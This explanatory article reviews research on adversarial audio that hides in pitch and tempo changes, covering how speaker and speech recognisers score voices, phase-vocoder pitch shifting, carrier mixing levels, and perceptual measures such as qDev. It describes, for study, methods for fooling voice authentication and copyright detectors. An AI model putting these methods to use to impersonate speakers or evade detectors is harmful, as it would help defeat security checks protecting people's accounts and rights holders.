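# Pitch and Rhythm Manipulation as a Disguise for Adversarial Audio

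## Recognisers, perturbations and the parts of a sound

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer while people still hear, or see, much the same thing. In audio, the input is a recording, and the model might transcribe the words, name the speaker or match a song against a catalogue. The perturbation is the difference between the altered recording and the original. Most early audio perturbations were faint noise, often audible as hiss. Some researchers now alter pitch or timing instead. Both vary naturally in speech, so a listener has little reason to suspect such changes.

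### From a voice to a decision

A speaker recogniser starts from a waveform, usually 16,000 numbers for each second of speech, and cuts it into short overlapping frames, typically 10 to 30 milliseconds long (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*). The system computes the strength of each frequency in each frame. These measurements, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Many systems then regroup the frequencies on the mel scale, which approximates how human hearing spaces them. A neural network reduces the result to a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The network is trained so that embeddings are close together for recordings of the same person and far apart for recordings of different people.

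Before it can recognise anyone, the system needs enrolment: a known speaker supplies some speech (12 to 60 seconds in the system that *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) describes) and the recogniser stores the embeddings. When a new voice arrives, the recogniser embeds that too and compares the two lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

S(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

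A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. The recogniser accepts a speaker if the score passes a threshold. *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting voices from cloning, sets the threshold at the score where the system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. The error rate at that point, the equal error rate, is the usual measure of a recogniser's quality, and it has become very low. *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.35% on a standard test with four-second clips, and 1.99% after the clips were degraded in 26 ways with codecs, filters and noise. Neither rate covers recordings altered deliberately to cause errors. Several attack papers also test older statistical models, which compute the score differently but still compare it with a threshold.

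Recognisers use the score for three tasks. The score of recording x against enrolled speaker i is S(x, i), and the threshold is θ.

- Verification tests one claimed identity. The system accepts if S(x, i) ≥ θ and otherwise rejects.
- Closed-set identification returns whichever enrolled speaker has the highest score, however low that score is. It never rejects anyone.
- Open-set identification finds the same top scorer, but returns the name only if the score reaches θ. Otherwise it rejects the voice as a stranger's.

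Suppose a stranger's voice scores 0.41 against Ann and 0.38 against Ben, and the threshold θ is 0.60. A closed-set system identifies the stranger as Ann, while an open-set system rejects the stranger. To pass as Ben, an attacker must raise Ben's score by a little over 0.03 in the closed-set system (if Ann's score stays the same) and by 0.22 in the open-set system. A success rate from a closed-set test therefore overstates how well the attack would work on an open-set system. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Who is Real Bob?* that, because of the threshold, they could not directly apply attacks designed for image classifiers and had to write a procedure to estimate θ first. Some current systems add another obstacle. The one in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* picks its top candidate with one embedding model and tests that candidate with another, so a perturbation would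 have to change the output of both models.

A speech recogniser starts from similar frames but extracts the words instead of the speaker's identity. Chen and colleagues write that an utterance carries both a text and a speaker, and that each kind of recogniser treats the other's signal as a nuisance. An attack built for one may therefore do nothing to the other. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an attack on DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that splits each second into 50 frames and gives, for every frame, a probability for each letter, for a space and for a blank. A decoder then merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that frames reading a, a, b, blank, blank, b become "abb". To make DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence, the attacker has to control that whole sequence, whereas an attack on a speaker recogniser only has to shift a score or two.

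Music copyright detectors commonly use fingerprinting. They pick out distinctive points in the spectrogram, such as frequencies with high energy, and search a database of known recordings for the same pattern. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Aware Attack*, exploited this by adding frequencies that create new fingerprints. Attackers of these detectors usually aim only to prevent a match, rather than to cause a particular wrong one.

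### The attack as an optimisation

Call the original recording x, the perturbation d, the recogniser f and the label the attacker wants y. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, state the problem in the form that most of the literature shares. Find a d such that

f(x + d) = y, while D(x, x + d) ≤ ε

where D measures how far the altered recording has moved from the original and ε is the budget. The plus sign can mislead. Any altered recording x′ fits the formula, because d is then simply x′ − x, even if the attacker added no new sound and only slowed the old one down.

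The statement leaves open which perturbations the search may consider and how D is defined. The search can allow any waveform, or only those produced by shifting pitch or changing speed. D can be a numerical distance or a prediction of what listeners would say. Work on pitch and rhythm manipulation changes the set of perturbations and often D as well.

How the attacker searches depends on what they can see. In a white-box attack they have the model itself, so they can compute how each sample of the waveform affects the answer and follow that gradient. They minimise

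J(x + d, y) + c · D(x, x + d)

where J, the loss, falls as the model comes closer to the wanted label and c sets the price of distortion.

A query-based attack doesn't need access to the model's internals. The attacker submits successive versions of the audio and learns from the scores or decisions the system returns. If the system returns only accept or reject, the attacker can't tell how close a failed attempt came and so needs more attempts. In the 2023 comparison by Duan and colleagues, an accept-or-reject attack called Occam needs about 10,000 queries, while FakeBob, the attack by Chen and colleagues that uses scores, needs about 5,000. Two attacks on speech recognisers need around 300,000 each. Making this many queries is feasible against a file-upload service but nearly impossible against a smart speaker in someone's home, because every attempt has to be played aloud.

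A transfer attack avoids querying the target model. The attacker builds a surrogate model, runs the white-box search on it, and relies on the result also fooling the target. Success depends on how similar the two models are.

Researchers define "black-box" differently. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, call an attacker who can read scores "grey-box" and reserve "black-box" for one who sees only accept or reject. Chen and colleagues call both black-box. The attackers in two papers that report black-box results may therefore have had quite different information.

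### What listeners hear and what a program measures

Audio engineers commonly describe a sound by its pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. Strictly speaking, pitch, timbre and loudness are sensations. *Four Distinctions for the Auditory "Wastebasket" of Timbre* criticises writers' habit of using the word timbre for the physical sound. The adversarial literature does this too, because a program can only work with physical properties that stand in for the sensations.

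Pitch is how high or low a sound seems. It corresponds to the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the waveform repeats. A voiced sound also contains harmonics at whole-number multiples of that frequency, so a voice at 200 Hz also has energy at 400, 600, 800 Hz and so on. Listeners use the spacing between harmonics to judge pitch. According to *Cortical encoding of pitch*, they hear the fundamental even when it is absent, so 400, 600 and 800 Hz played together have a pitch of 200 Hz. Going up one semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, multiplies the frequency by about 1.059, so the A at 440 Hz rises to about 466 Hz. Going up twelve semitones doubles the frequency.

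Rhythm is the pattern of how long each note or syllable lasts and how long the gaps between them are. The crudest way to change it is to play the recording faster or slower, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, lists an attack on speech recognisers that changes only the playback speed. Playing a recording faster also raises its pitch, and changing either one alone takes extra processing.

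Timbre is the tone colour that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note at the same volume. It depends largely on the relative strength of the harmonics. *Neural and behavioral investigations into timbre perception* calls timbre the principal determinant of phonetic identity in speech, which is what makes one vowel differ from another. An attacker who disturbs timbre therefore risks damaging the words. The attacker can change pitch a fair amount in English without doing so, but has less freedom in Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes one word from another.

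Duan and colleagues, in the 2022 music study, measure timbre with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the spectrum's shape. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that these coefficients are also the most popular input to speaker recognisers. A change that leaves the coefficients alone may be hard to hear as a change of timbre, but it also would not affect a recogniser that uses only those coefficients.

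Loudness is the perceived intensity of a sound. Programs usually estimate it roughly, from the logarithm of the energy in each frame, but two tones of equal physical intensity can differ in loudness if their frequencies differ.

### Where numerical distance goes wrong

Most attack papers choose D from the Lp norms, a family of measures of the size of d. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every sample. The L∞ norm is the largest change at any single sample. Both are easy to compute and optimise, and a norm of zero guarantees that nothing has changed.

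The guarantee holds only near zero. Duan and colleagues give a counterexample from music in which the perturbation is an exact copy of the song, d = x. By either norm the change is as large as the song itself, about as drastic as these attacks get, yet the listener hears the same song 6 decibels louder.

Changes in timing distort the measure even more. Delaying a pure 500 Hz tone by one millisecond, half a cycle, puts every peak where a trough used to be. The difference between the two waveforms then has twice the amplitude of the original, yet the tone sounds identical. If a sentence is spoken slightly faster, a sample-by-sample comparison is matching different syllables after a few words. An attacker who must stay within a small Lp limit can therefore hardly change pitch or tempo, and adds noise instead.

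A perturbation can also be small by this measure and still be audible. The perturbations of Carlini and Wagner were on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech, so their loudest sample was about 3% of the speech's loudest. Carlini and Wagner conceded that decibels might not be a perfect measure, but expected a small enough perturbation to be imperceptible. A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) reported in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could hear these perturbations. They replaced the norm as the final constraint with one based on masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies.

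Duan and colleagues examined two seconds of the song "Boom Boom Pow" after an earlier norm-limited attack had altered it. The waveform had barely changed, but the third harmonic was squashed, the pitch contour visibly departed from the original, and the timing no longer lined up cleanly. They conclude that a norm limits loudness but has no clear relation to harmonics, pitch or timing. A norm works better when only the noise varies, since listeners tend to rate quieter noise better.

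### Noise, altered sound and background sound

In the 2023 paper, Duan and colleagues use the term "carrier" for the kind of sound from which an attacker makes a perturbation, and they sort carriers into three families. Noise carriers usually begin as random noise, which the search then reshapes sample by sample. Feature-twisted carriers come from changing the pitch or rhythm of an existing sound, in the simplest case the original speech. Environmental carriers are recordings of things like traffic, wind or a brook, mixed in at chosen strengths. An attacker can easily combine the families, for example by shifting the pitch of a brook recording.

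Unlike a noise attack, which tries to go unnoticed, a feature-twisted attack often relies on disguise. The listener may hear that the voice is high or the phrase hurried, but the attacker hopes they will attribute it to the speaker. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tested SMACK, an attack that alters the way a sentence is spoken, and found that its samples were plainly audible but stayed clear and close to ordinary speech.

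Whether listeners notice the disguise depends partly on whether they can compare it with the original. Someone who hears only the altered clip may accept a voice two semitones too high, but a volunteer in a listening study who is asked to rate how similar the two clips are will notice at once. The similarity test is much stricter, so a poor score on it does not necessarily mean that a passer-by would suspect tampering. A "feature-twisted" sound is also not necessarily a natural one, and nobody will take a voice raised by two octaves for ordinary speech.

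### From hiss to intonation

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack set the pattern for attacks that add noise. With full access to DeepSpeech, they could make it transcribe any recording as any phrase they chose, with 100% success, though each example took about an hour to compute. According to Lan and colleagues, other researchers first fooled a speaker recogniser with an adversarial perturbation that same year. In 2019, Qin and colleagues hid the noise better, while Chen and colleagues' attack did not need access to the model's internals but still limited the noise by its L∞ norm.

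In 2022, Duan and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how far altered music departed from the original. They fitted a model that predicts those ratings from changes in the four features, then searched for perturbations with a low predicted rating that would still get past YouTube's copyright detector. In 2023, Yu, Chang and colleagues moved from music to speech and its prosody (the melody, timing and stress of a spoken sentence) in *SMACK*. The parrot-training paper of the same year compared all three families of carrier on speaker recognisers, using surrogates trained on synthetic copies of the target's voice.

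Many impostors now find voice cloning easier than adversarial perturbation. Kamel and colleagues, who surveyed work up to March 2026, judge that perturbations succeed when the attacker has full access to the model but often fail when played through a loudspeaker across a room. In their judgement, cloned voices need no such access and routinely fool both people and machines.

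## How pitch and rhythm are altered to make a carrier

Shifting pitch or twisting rhythm covers four procedures that put quite different sounds into the file that reaches the recogniser, although researchers write about them as a single technique.

The simplest method is to change a recording's pitch or speed and submit only the altered version. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, shifted clips meant for detectors of synthetic speech up or down by 1, 5 or 12 semitones. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, changed the speed of music by factors between 0.7 and 1.4, which also shifts the pitch by up to about six semitones either way. They point out that anyone can do this with free audio software. Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026), in *SARA*, changed the timing and pitch of recordings to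 test language models that listen to a clip and explain whether the voice is real.

The attacker can also leave the speech unchanged and add an altered copy of it, turned down so that the original dominates. Duan and colleagues did this with pitch-shifted copies in their 2023 paper. The attacker then literally adds d to x, where d is the copy multiplied by a volume setting.

The attacker can also alter an unrelated background sound and add it to the original audio. The main attack in the same paper mixes in several at once, as x + γ₁δ₁ + γ₂δ₂ + …, where each δ is a pitch-shifted background sound and each γ is its volume. Many of these sounds have no pitch in the strict sense. Shifting the sound of a brook up by five semitones multiplies all its frequencies by about 1.33, which makes the water sound brighter, and few listeners know how a particular brook should sound.

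Finally, the attacker can have a generator re-speak the sentence with different intonation and timing. SMACK works this way. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, reports that SMACK produces its audio with a generative model. Unlike a plain pitch shift, which moves the whole sentence up or down, a generator can raise the pitch of one word without changing the next.

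Published descriptions blur these differences. *MAIA* (2025), a paper on attacking music recognisers, says SMACK perturbs features like pitch and rhythm, which would fit any of the four. Duan and colleagues cite SMACK as the precedent for their pitch-shifted carriers, although SMACK adds no second sound to the speech. A reader who sees "25 semitones" in such a paper needs to know whether the listener hears a voice shifted that far or normal speech with a faint shifted copy underneath.

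### Making a recording longer at the same pitch

To raise a recording's pitch without shortening it, a program can stretch the recording and then play the longer version faster. Stretching is the difficult part because playing the samples more slowly would lower the pitch. The program has to lengthen the sound without changing the frequency of its oscillations.

A common tool for this is the phase vocoder. It starts from the same short overlapping frames as a spectrogram, but for each frequency channel it keeps the phase as well as the strength. The phase is the point in its cycle that the oscillation has reached when the frame begins. The program then lays the frames out again at a different spacing. If frames start every a samples in the original and every b samples in the output, the stretch factor is

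α = b / a

and the output is α times as long.

Moving the frames apart misaligns the waveforms where the frames overlap. Suppose the recording contains a steady 220 Hz tone and the frames start 10 milliseconds apart. The tone completes 2.2 cycles between one frame's start and the next, so each frame begins 0.2 of a cycle further on than the last. If the frames are then spaced 15 milliseconds apart, to stretch the recording by a factor of 1.5, the tone should complete 3.3 cycles between starts, and each frame should begin 0.3 of a cycle further on. The shift is still 0.2, so the overlapping frames partly cancel.

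The phase vocoder corrects this by recomputing the phase, φ, of each channel in each frame n:

φ_new(n) = φ_new(n − 1) + b · ω(n)

Here ω(n) is the rate, per sample, at which the phase advanced in the original. A measured phase of 0.2 could mean 0.2, 1.2 or 2.2 cycles, so the program chooses the candidate closest to the number expected at the channel's centre frequency. In a channel centred on 215 Hz, a tone would complete about 2.15 cycles in 10 milliseconds, so 2.2 is the nearest candidate and the tone must be at 220 Hz. After correcting the phases, the program converts the frames back to sound and adds them together where they overlap.

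An attacker who wants to change only the tempo can stop here. Setting α = 2 halves the speech rate, and α = 0.5 doubles it. The pitch stays the same, apart from any processing faults.

Some programs stretch audio without analyzing its frequencies. Lecture slides from the South Korean university KAIST describe one such method, which slides each frame until its waveform correlates best with the preceding frame's, then overlaps the two at that point.

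### From a longer recording to a higher one

The program resamples the stretched recording to shift its pitch. It computes new samples at a different spacing, so that the recording plays α times faster. KAIST's slides describe the method as stretching by α and then resampling by the same α. For a rise of two semitones, α is about 1.122. Stretching lengthens a three-second clip to 3.37 seconds without changing its pitch. Resampling then shortens it back to three seconds and makes every frequency 1.122 times higher. To lower the pitch, the program shortens the clip first and then plays it more slowly.

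Uddin and colleagues describe the same two steps, but the equation they print beside the description is for a filter, which scales the strength of each frequency. A filter of that kind can't move a sound from one frequency to another, so anyone repeating the experiment should follow the written description rather than the equation.

An attacker who skips the stretching and only resamples changes pitch and tempo together, as Dugelay and colleagues did.

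The size of a shift from frequency f to frequency f′, in semitones, is

n = 12 log₂(f′/f), or equivalently f′ = f × 2^(n/12)

Pitch shifting multiplies the frequency of every harmonic by the same ratio. Shifting a 120 Hz voice up by two semitones moves its harmonics at 120, 240 and 360 Hz to about 135, 269 and 404 Hz. They are still whole-number multiples of the lowest one, so the result sounds like one voice at one pitch. Adding 15 Hz to each harmonic would break that pattern.

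Resampling also moves the formants. The vocal folds produce the harmonics of a voice, and the throat, mouth and nose strengthen some bands of frequencies, called formants, and weaken others. The positions of the formants vary with the vowel and with the length of the vocal tract, which differs from person to person and helps to identify a speaker. For a man saying a neutral vowel, they lie at roughly 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz.

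When that man raises his own pitch, his harmonics spread out while his formants stay more or less in place. If a program instead raises the pitch by stretching and resampling his recording, the formants shift along with the harmonics. A rise of two semitones moves the 500 Hz formant to 561 Hz, as if his vocal tract were 11% shorter, about 15 centimetres instead of 17. The table shows how quickly larger shifts imply implausible vocal tract lengths.

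| Shift in semitones | Frequency ratio | A 120 Hz voice becomes | A 500 Hz formant becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25 | 0.236 | 28 Hz | 118 Hz |
| −12 | 0.5 | 60 Hz | 250 Hz |
| −2 | 0.891 | 107 Hz | 445 Hz |
| +2 | 1.122 | 135 Hz | 561 Hz |
| +12 | 2 | 240 Hz | 1,000 Hz |
| +25 | 4.238 | 509 Hz | 2,119 Hz |

Speech engineers can change the pitch of a recording with a method called pitch-synchronous overlap-add. The program cuts the waveform into short overlapping pieces, each centred on one pulse of the vocal folds. It sets the pieces closer together to raise the pitch or further apart to lower it, and repeats or drops a few to keep the recording the same length. Each piece keeps its shape, so the formants stay roughly where they were.

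The choice of pitch-shifting method could affect an attack on a speaker recogniser as much as the number of semitones does. Moving the formants has a direct effect on the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients that many recognisers use, so a method that keeps the formants in place would disturb those coefficients much less. Duan and colleagues don't name their pitch-shifting algorithm, so a reader can't tell whether their carriers fooled recognisers through the new pitch, the shifted formants or both.

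### What goes wrong at large settings

The phase correction treats each frequency channel as a separate steady tone, which suits a held note on a flute. But the burst at the start of a p or a t contains many frequencies at once and sounds sharp only because they all peak together. When the program advances each channel separately, the peaks drift apart and the burst spreads out, an effect engineers call transient smearing. The same loss of alignment can make a sound seem echoing and distant, a fault called phasiness.

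One remedy is to find the strongest frequencies in each frame and lock the phases of neighbouring channels to theirs. This reduces phasiness, but *A time-scale modification dataset with subjective quality labels* (2020) notes that such methods can introduce a metallic roughness. Another approach is to split the recording into tones, transients and noise and treat each differently. The method in *Enhanced Fuzzy Decomposition of Sound Into Sines, Transients, and Noise* (2022) moves the transients to their new positions without stretching them, and they are visibly sharper in a music excerpt slowed to half speed.

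Průša and Holighaus (2022), in *Phase Vocoder Done Right*, instead compute the phase from neighbouring frequencies as well as from the previous frame. Eight people with a background in acoustics compared the result with a classical phase vocoder and three commercial programs, using seven music excerpts. Průša and Holighaus discarded the scores of two listeners who regularly failed to identify a hidden copy of the reference. Listeners scored each alternative from −3 (much worse than the new method) to 3 (much better). The classical phase vocoder averaged −2.1 when the excerpts were stretched to 1.5 times their original length and −1.7 at twice the length. The commercial programs came fairly close at 1.5, with averages between −0.9 and −0.2, but two of them fell to about −1.5 at twice the length.

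The test was small, and it ranked the methods against one another without measuring how close any of them came to sounding unaltered. None of the excerpts was ordinary speech. Průša and Holighaus concede that their method is not the best choice for a single speaking voice, probably because the fundamental falls out of sync with its harmonics, which listeners tend to find unnatural.

Shifting the pitch up 25 semitones requires a stretch of 4.24 before the resampling, more than twice the largest factor in that test. It also discards most of the spectrum, because a recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. Everything above about 1,890 Hz in the original is lost, including much of what distinguishes an s from an f. Shifting down 25 semitones moves all the recording's frequencies below about 1,890 Hz, so it sounds like a muffled growl.

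According to KAIST's slides, this kind of pitch shifting is usable up to about two semitones either way, and the change of timbre is quite audible in speech and singing. This range is a teacher's rule of thumb, without listening data to support it. Of the shifts Uddin and colleagues used, only the one-semitone steps fall within it.

Large pitch shifts also make experiments harder to interpret. A recogniser may fail on heavily processed speech mainly because the processing smeared consonants or removed high frequencies, rather than because the pitch changed. Shifting a clip up and then back down would help separate these causes, because the clip returns to its original pitch but keeps the processing damage.

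### Mixing in a copy: an example

When the altered sound is a carrier, its level matters as well as its pitch. Duan and colleagues control this with the signal-to-carrier ratio:

signal-to-carrier ratio = 10 log₁₀(E_speech / E_carrier)

E is the energy of a sound, the sum of its squared samples. At a ratio of 0 decibels, the speech and the carrier have equal energy, and a higher ratio means the carrier is quieter relative to the speech.

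If a man speaks at 120 Hz, a copy of his speech shifted up two semitones is at about 135 Hz. To make the copy 15 decibels quieter than the speech, the attacker gives it about 1/32 of the speech's energy, since 10^(15/10) is 31.6. Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so if the copy starts with the same energy as the speech, the attacker multiplies its samples by 0.178 and adds them to the original. The total energy rises by only about 3%.

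The mixture contains two interleaved sets of harmonics, one starting at 120 Hz and the other at 135 Hz. Tones this close together beat, so if the copy's fundamental is also 15 decibels weaker, the combined sound in that region swells and fades by about 18% some 15 times a second. A listener would probably notice a slight roughness in the voice before noticing a second speaker.

A copy shifted up 25 semitones has its lowest harmonic at 509 Hz, near the fourth harmonic of the real voice, and sounds like a thin, squeaky version of the same sentence beneath the normal speech. A copy shifted down by the same amount has a fundamental of 28 Hz, about that of the lowest key on a piano, where the ear begins to pick out separate pulses. Both copies are more than two octaves from the original, so neither could replace the man's voice, but at 1/32 of the energy, either might pass for interference or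 a faulty loudspeaker.

The 15-decibel ratio describes the clip as a whole, so the balance between speech and carrier can vary widely from moment to moment. When the man pauses, no speech covers the carrier. A pitch-shifted copy of his speech with the same length pauses when he does, but the sound of a brook continues, and a copy at a different tempo pauses at different times.

### The settings in the 2023 experiments

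For their listening study, Duan and colleagues shifted speech up and down by 25 semitones, added the results to the original speech at various signal-to-carrier ratios, and changed the speech rate to between 0.5 and 2 times normal. When they generated adversarial examples, they allowed shifts of up to 25 semitones in steps of one, and rates from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. They chose among these settings with a grid search, which tries them in turn.

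There are 51 pitch settings, counting no shift, and ten rates, so even combining every pitch with every rate gives only 510 versions of a sentence. A noise attack, by contrast, can adjust 16,000 numbers for each second of audio.

Equal steps in rate also change the length of the audio by different amounts. Going from 1.8 to 2.0 shortens it by a tenth, while going from 0.4 to 0.2 doubles it. At 0.2, a three-second sentence lasts fifteen seconds. The researchers trained their model of audibility on ratings from volunteers who had heard nothing slower than 0.5, so its scores for rates of 0.2 and 0.4 are not based on human judgements of speech that slow.

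The level of the altered copy is harder to establish because Duan and colleagues don't state one for the feature-twisted examples in their main comparison of carriers. In a later test, they combined several pitch-shifted copies and limited the total to 0.08. They call this an energy limit, but their formula applies it to the weights that multiply the waveforms. If a single copy starts with the same energy as the speech, a weight of 0.08 gives a signal-to-carrier ratio of about 22 decibels, while 0.08 of the energy gives only 11, which would make the carrier far easier to hear.

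Changing the rhythm creates another difficulty because the re-timed copy drifts out of sync with the original speech. At rate R, a word that starts t seconds into the original starts t/R seconds into the copy. If R is 0.8, a word at two seconds arrives half a second late, and a word at four seconds arrives one second late. Added to the original, the copy would sound like someone repeating the sentence and falling steadily behind. It would also continue after the original had finished, unless the attacker cut it off.

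Duan and colleagues don't explain how they handled the difference in length between the re-timed speech and the original. They write that they added the pitch-shifted carriers to the original speech, but for rhythm they write only that they sped the speech up and slowed it down. They may have added the re-timed speech as a second voice, in which case they had to trim it or pad the original with silence, or they may have submitted it on its own.

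The reported signal-to-carrier ratios hint at whether the re-timed recording replaces the original or is added to it. If it replaces the original, the perturbation is the difference between two waveforms that no longer match. When the two have similar energy, that difference has about twice the energy of the speech, so the ratio is about −3 decibels. The results for feature-twisted carriers include ratios between 10 and 20 decibels, which would make sense for a quiet added copy. But the researchers plot pitch and rhythm changes together, so those ratios could come from the pitch-shifted clips alone.

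## Measuring what listeners notice

The signal-to-carrier ratio gives the level of a carrier, but an evaluator also needs to know whether people would notice it. In their 2022 music study, Duan and colleagues fitted a model to listeners' ratings to predict this. They call the prediction qDev, for "quantified deviation".

### Building qDev

The study used 60 pairs of five-second clips from eight genres. Each pair contained an original and an altered version, to which the researchers had added either bursts of noise at various levels or extra notes, chosen at random from the range of a piano and played on different instruments. They did not change the pitch or tempo of the music itself, so the ratings cover only the pitch and rhythm of the added sounds.

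Thirty-five student volunteers rated the difference within each pair from 0 to 5. They all used the same earphones and listened as often as they liked. A rating below 1 meant they heard no disturbance, and a rating between 1 and 2 meant they noticed it only after several hearings. Between 2 and 3, the disturbance was noticeable but not noisy, and above 4 it was very noisy.

To measure the same differences by program, Duan and colleagues cut both clips into short frames and computed the pitch, timbre and loudness of each frame. They then had to decide which frames to compare. If the altered clip runs slightly ahead, its tenth frame may correspond to the original's eleventh. A method called dynamic time warping finds the pairing with the smallest total difference. For two sequences a and b, it fills in a table with the rule

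C(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + the smallest of C(i − 1, j), C(i, j − 1) and C(i − 1, j − 1)

where C(i, j) is the lowest total for matching the first i frames of one clip with the first j frames of the other. Suppose the original's pitch runs 200, 200, 220, 240 Hz and the altered clip's runs 200, 220, 240, 240 Hz. Compared frame by frame, they differ by 20 Hz in two places. Dynamic time warping matches both of the original's 200 Hz frames to the altered clip's single one, and its last frame to both 240 Hz frames, so the total difference is zero. The melody is the same and only the timing has changed.

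The timing change shows up in the path, which lists the matched frames of the two clips. The path plots as a straight line if the clips keep pace and a crooked one if the altered clip speeds up and slows down. The rhythm deviation is the error left after fitting a straight line to the path.

Under this definition, the method detects uneven timing much better than a uniform change of speed. A clip that runs 20% faster throughout still produces a straight path, but with a different slope. If the program has kept the pitch constant, the matched frames also agree in pitch, timbre and loudness. All four deviations should then be close to zero, although a listener with both clips would hear the difference at once.

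Each pair of clips has four numbers, one per feature, and an average rating. Duan and colleagues tried five kinds of regression to predict the rating from these numbers. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts pairs by a series of thresholds, such as whether the loudness deviation exceeds a certain value, and predicts the average rating of the training pairs in the same group. The forest's mean squared error was 0.154, or a typical error of about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. Support vector regression was second best with a mean squared error of 0.856, and ordinary linear regression had 1.235.

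### How far to trust it

Duan and colleagues compared qDev with older measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure ranks the clips in the same order as the listeners did and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. qDev scored 0.96, the L2 norm 0.39, the L∞ norm 0.09 and the signal-to-noise ratio 0.01.

The comparison favours qDev because the researchers fitted it to these ratings, and a random forest can fit 60 data points very closely. The norms and the signal-to-noise ratio involve no fitting. This doesn't affect the older measures' poor results, however, and one of the study's examples shows how they can arise. Duan and colleagues added either random noise or a second instrument playing the song's notes. The instrument changed the loudness more (a deviation of 2,873, against 1,988 for the noise), but its qDev was lower (2.23, against 3.86).

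They also refitted the forest leaving out one feature at a time. Removing loudness raised the error from 0.154 to 0.354, removing either pitch or timbre raised it to 0.189, and removing rhythm raised it only to 0.158. Loudness is the one feature that a norm limits, so level does matter, even if the correlations suggest otherwise. Listeners may also notice timing, despite the small effect of removing rhythm. No clip in the study had been re-timed, and the rhythm measure depends on the same pitch contours as the pitch measure, which could therefore supply some of the missing information.

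A second listening test gives a better measure of qDev's accuracy. Fourteen of the original volunteers and 15 new ones rated fresh clips from four attacks: one that minimises qDev, an earlier norm-limited attack, a version of that attack with masking, and plain random noise. The mean squared error was 0.41 for the returning listeners and 0.58 for the new ones, which means qDev typically missed their ratings by about 0.64 and 0.76 points. It can therefore separate a good clip from a bad one, but not two similar clips. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a fall from 2.1 to 2.0 may mean nothing.

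For classical music, the new listeners also judged the attack that minimises qDev more harshly, giving it an average rating of 1.61 against 0.71 from the returning group. They were slightly more lenient about the norm-limited attack, at 2.91 against 3.15. This pattern could mean that qDev partly reflected the first group's habits and the attack exploited them, but with groups this small it could also be chance. Both groups still thought the qDev attack sounded much better than its rivals.

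qDev's accuracy also depends on the kinds of sound in its training data. When Duan and colleagues fitted it to the clips with added notes and left out those with added noise, the errors in the second round jumped to 2.01 and 2.29. *MAIA* raises a related worry, that reliance on subjective ratings could limit how well the approach generalises. An evaluator who applies qDev to a song shifted by three semitones is asking for a prediction about a kind of change that none of the 35 listeners heard.

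### A larger model for music

Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) did include such changes in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. They altered each of 3,000 ten-second clips in six ways, using pitch shifts of up to five semitones, speed changes of up to 20%, three kinds of noise, and compression of the range between loud and soft.

Two hundred volunteers, 50 of them with a background in music, first rated the resulting 18,000 pairs from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). One listener's 2 may be another's 3, so Liu and colleagues added a second task. Volunteers heard the original and two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. Six versions of each clip form 15 possible pairs, which makes 45,000 comparisons in total. A version's score is the number of times volunteers chose it.

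Existing measures predicted both the ratings and the choices poorly. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the ratings and 0.26 with the choices. The best existing measure, which compares clips using the internal features of a music network called MERT, reached 0.35 and 0.44.

Liu and colleagues then trained their own model by putting a smaller network on top of MERT. The training moves the embeddings of a clip and its altered version closer together and those of different clips further apart. The distance between two embeddings is the predicted difference. On the fifth of the data held back for testing, the predicted difference had a correlation of 0.65 with the listeners' choices.

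The 0.65 comes from clips outside the training set and qDev's 0.96 does not, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a worse measure. Nobody has compared the two on the same clips. Liu and colleagues left qDev out of their test, and they object that dynamic time warping doesn't work with gradient-based training.

Their model also has problems as a measure for pitch and tempo attacks. Liu and colleagues describe the alterations used in training as imperceptible, but these include shifts of five semitones, which anyone comparing two clips would hear. During training, the network also receives the type and strength of each alteration. An evaluator with a suspicious recording wouldn't have that information, and Liu and colleagues don't explain what the model should use instead. They also don't report results separately for each kind of alteration, so the result for pitch shifts could be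 much better or worse than the overall 0.65.

### Listening without the original

In all these tests the volunteers could compare the altered clip with the original. Someone who comes across a video online can't do that, so in 2022 Duan and colleagues also played 16 altered 30-second clips without the originals. Volunteers who knew the song rated the clip against their memory of it. The others were asked whether anything seemed abnormal and could answer yes, no or not sure.

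Among volunteers who didn't know the songs, the returning group gave 84 answers and the new group gave 78. Duan and colleagues report that listeners did not clearly notice anything in 81% of the returning group's answers and 70% of the new group's, apparently counting "not sure" along with "no". These percentages are probably averages over the eight genres, since the exact figure for the returning group, 81.25%, is not a whole number of answers out of 84. Nobody in either group found fault with the R&B clips, but in at least 30% of the answers about rock, listeners said the clip was abnormal.

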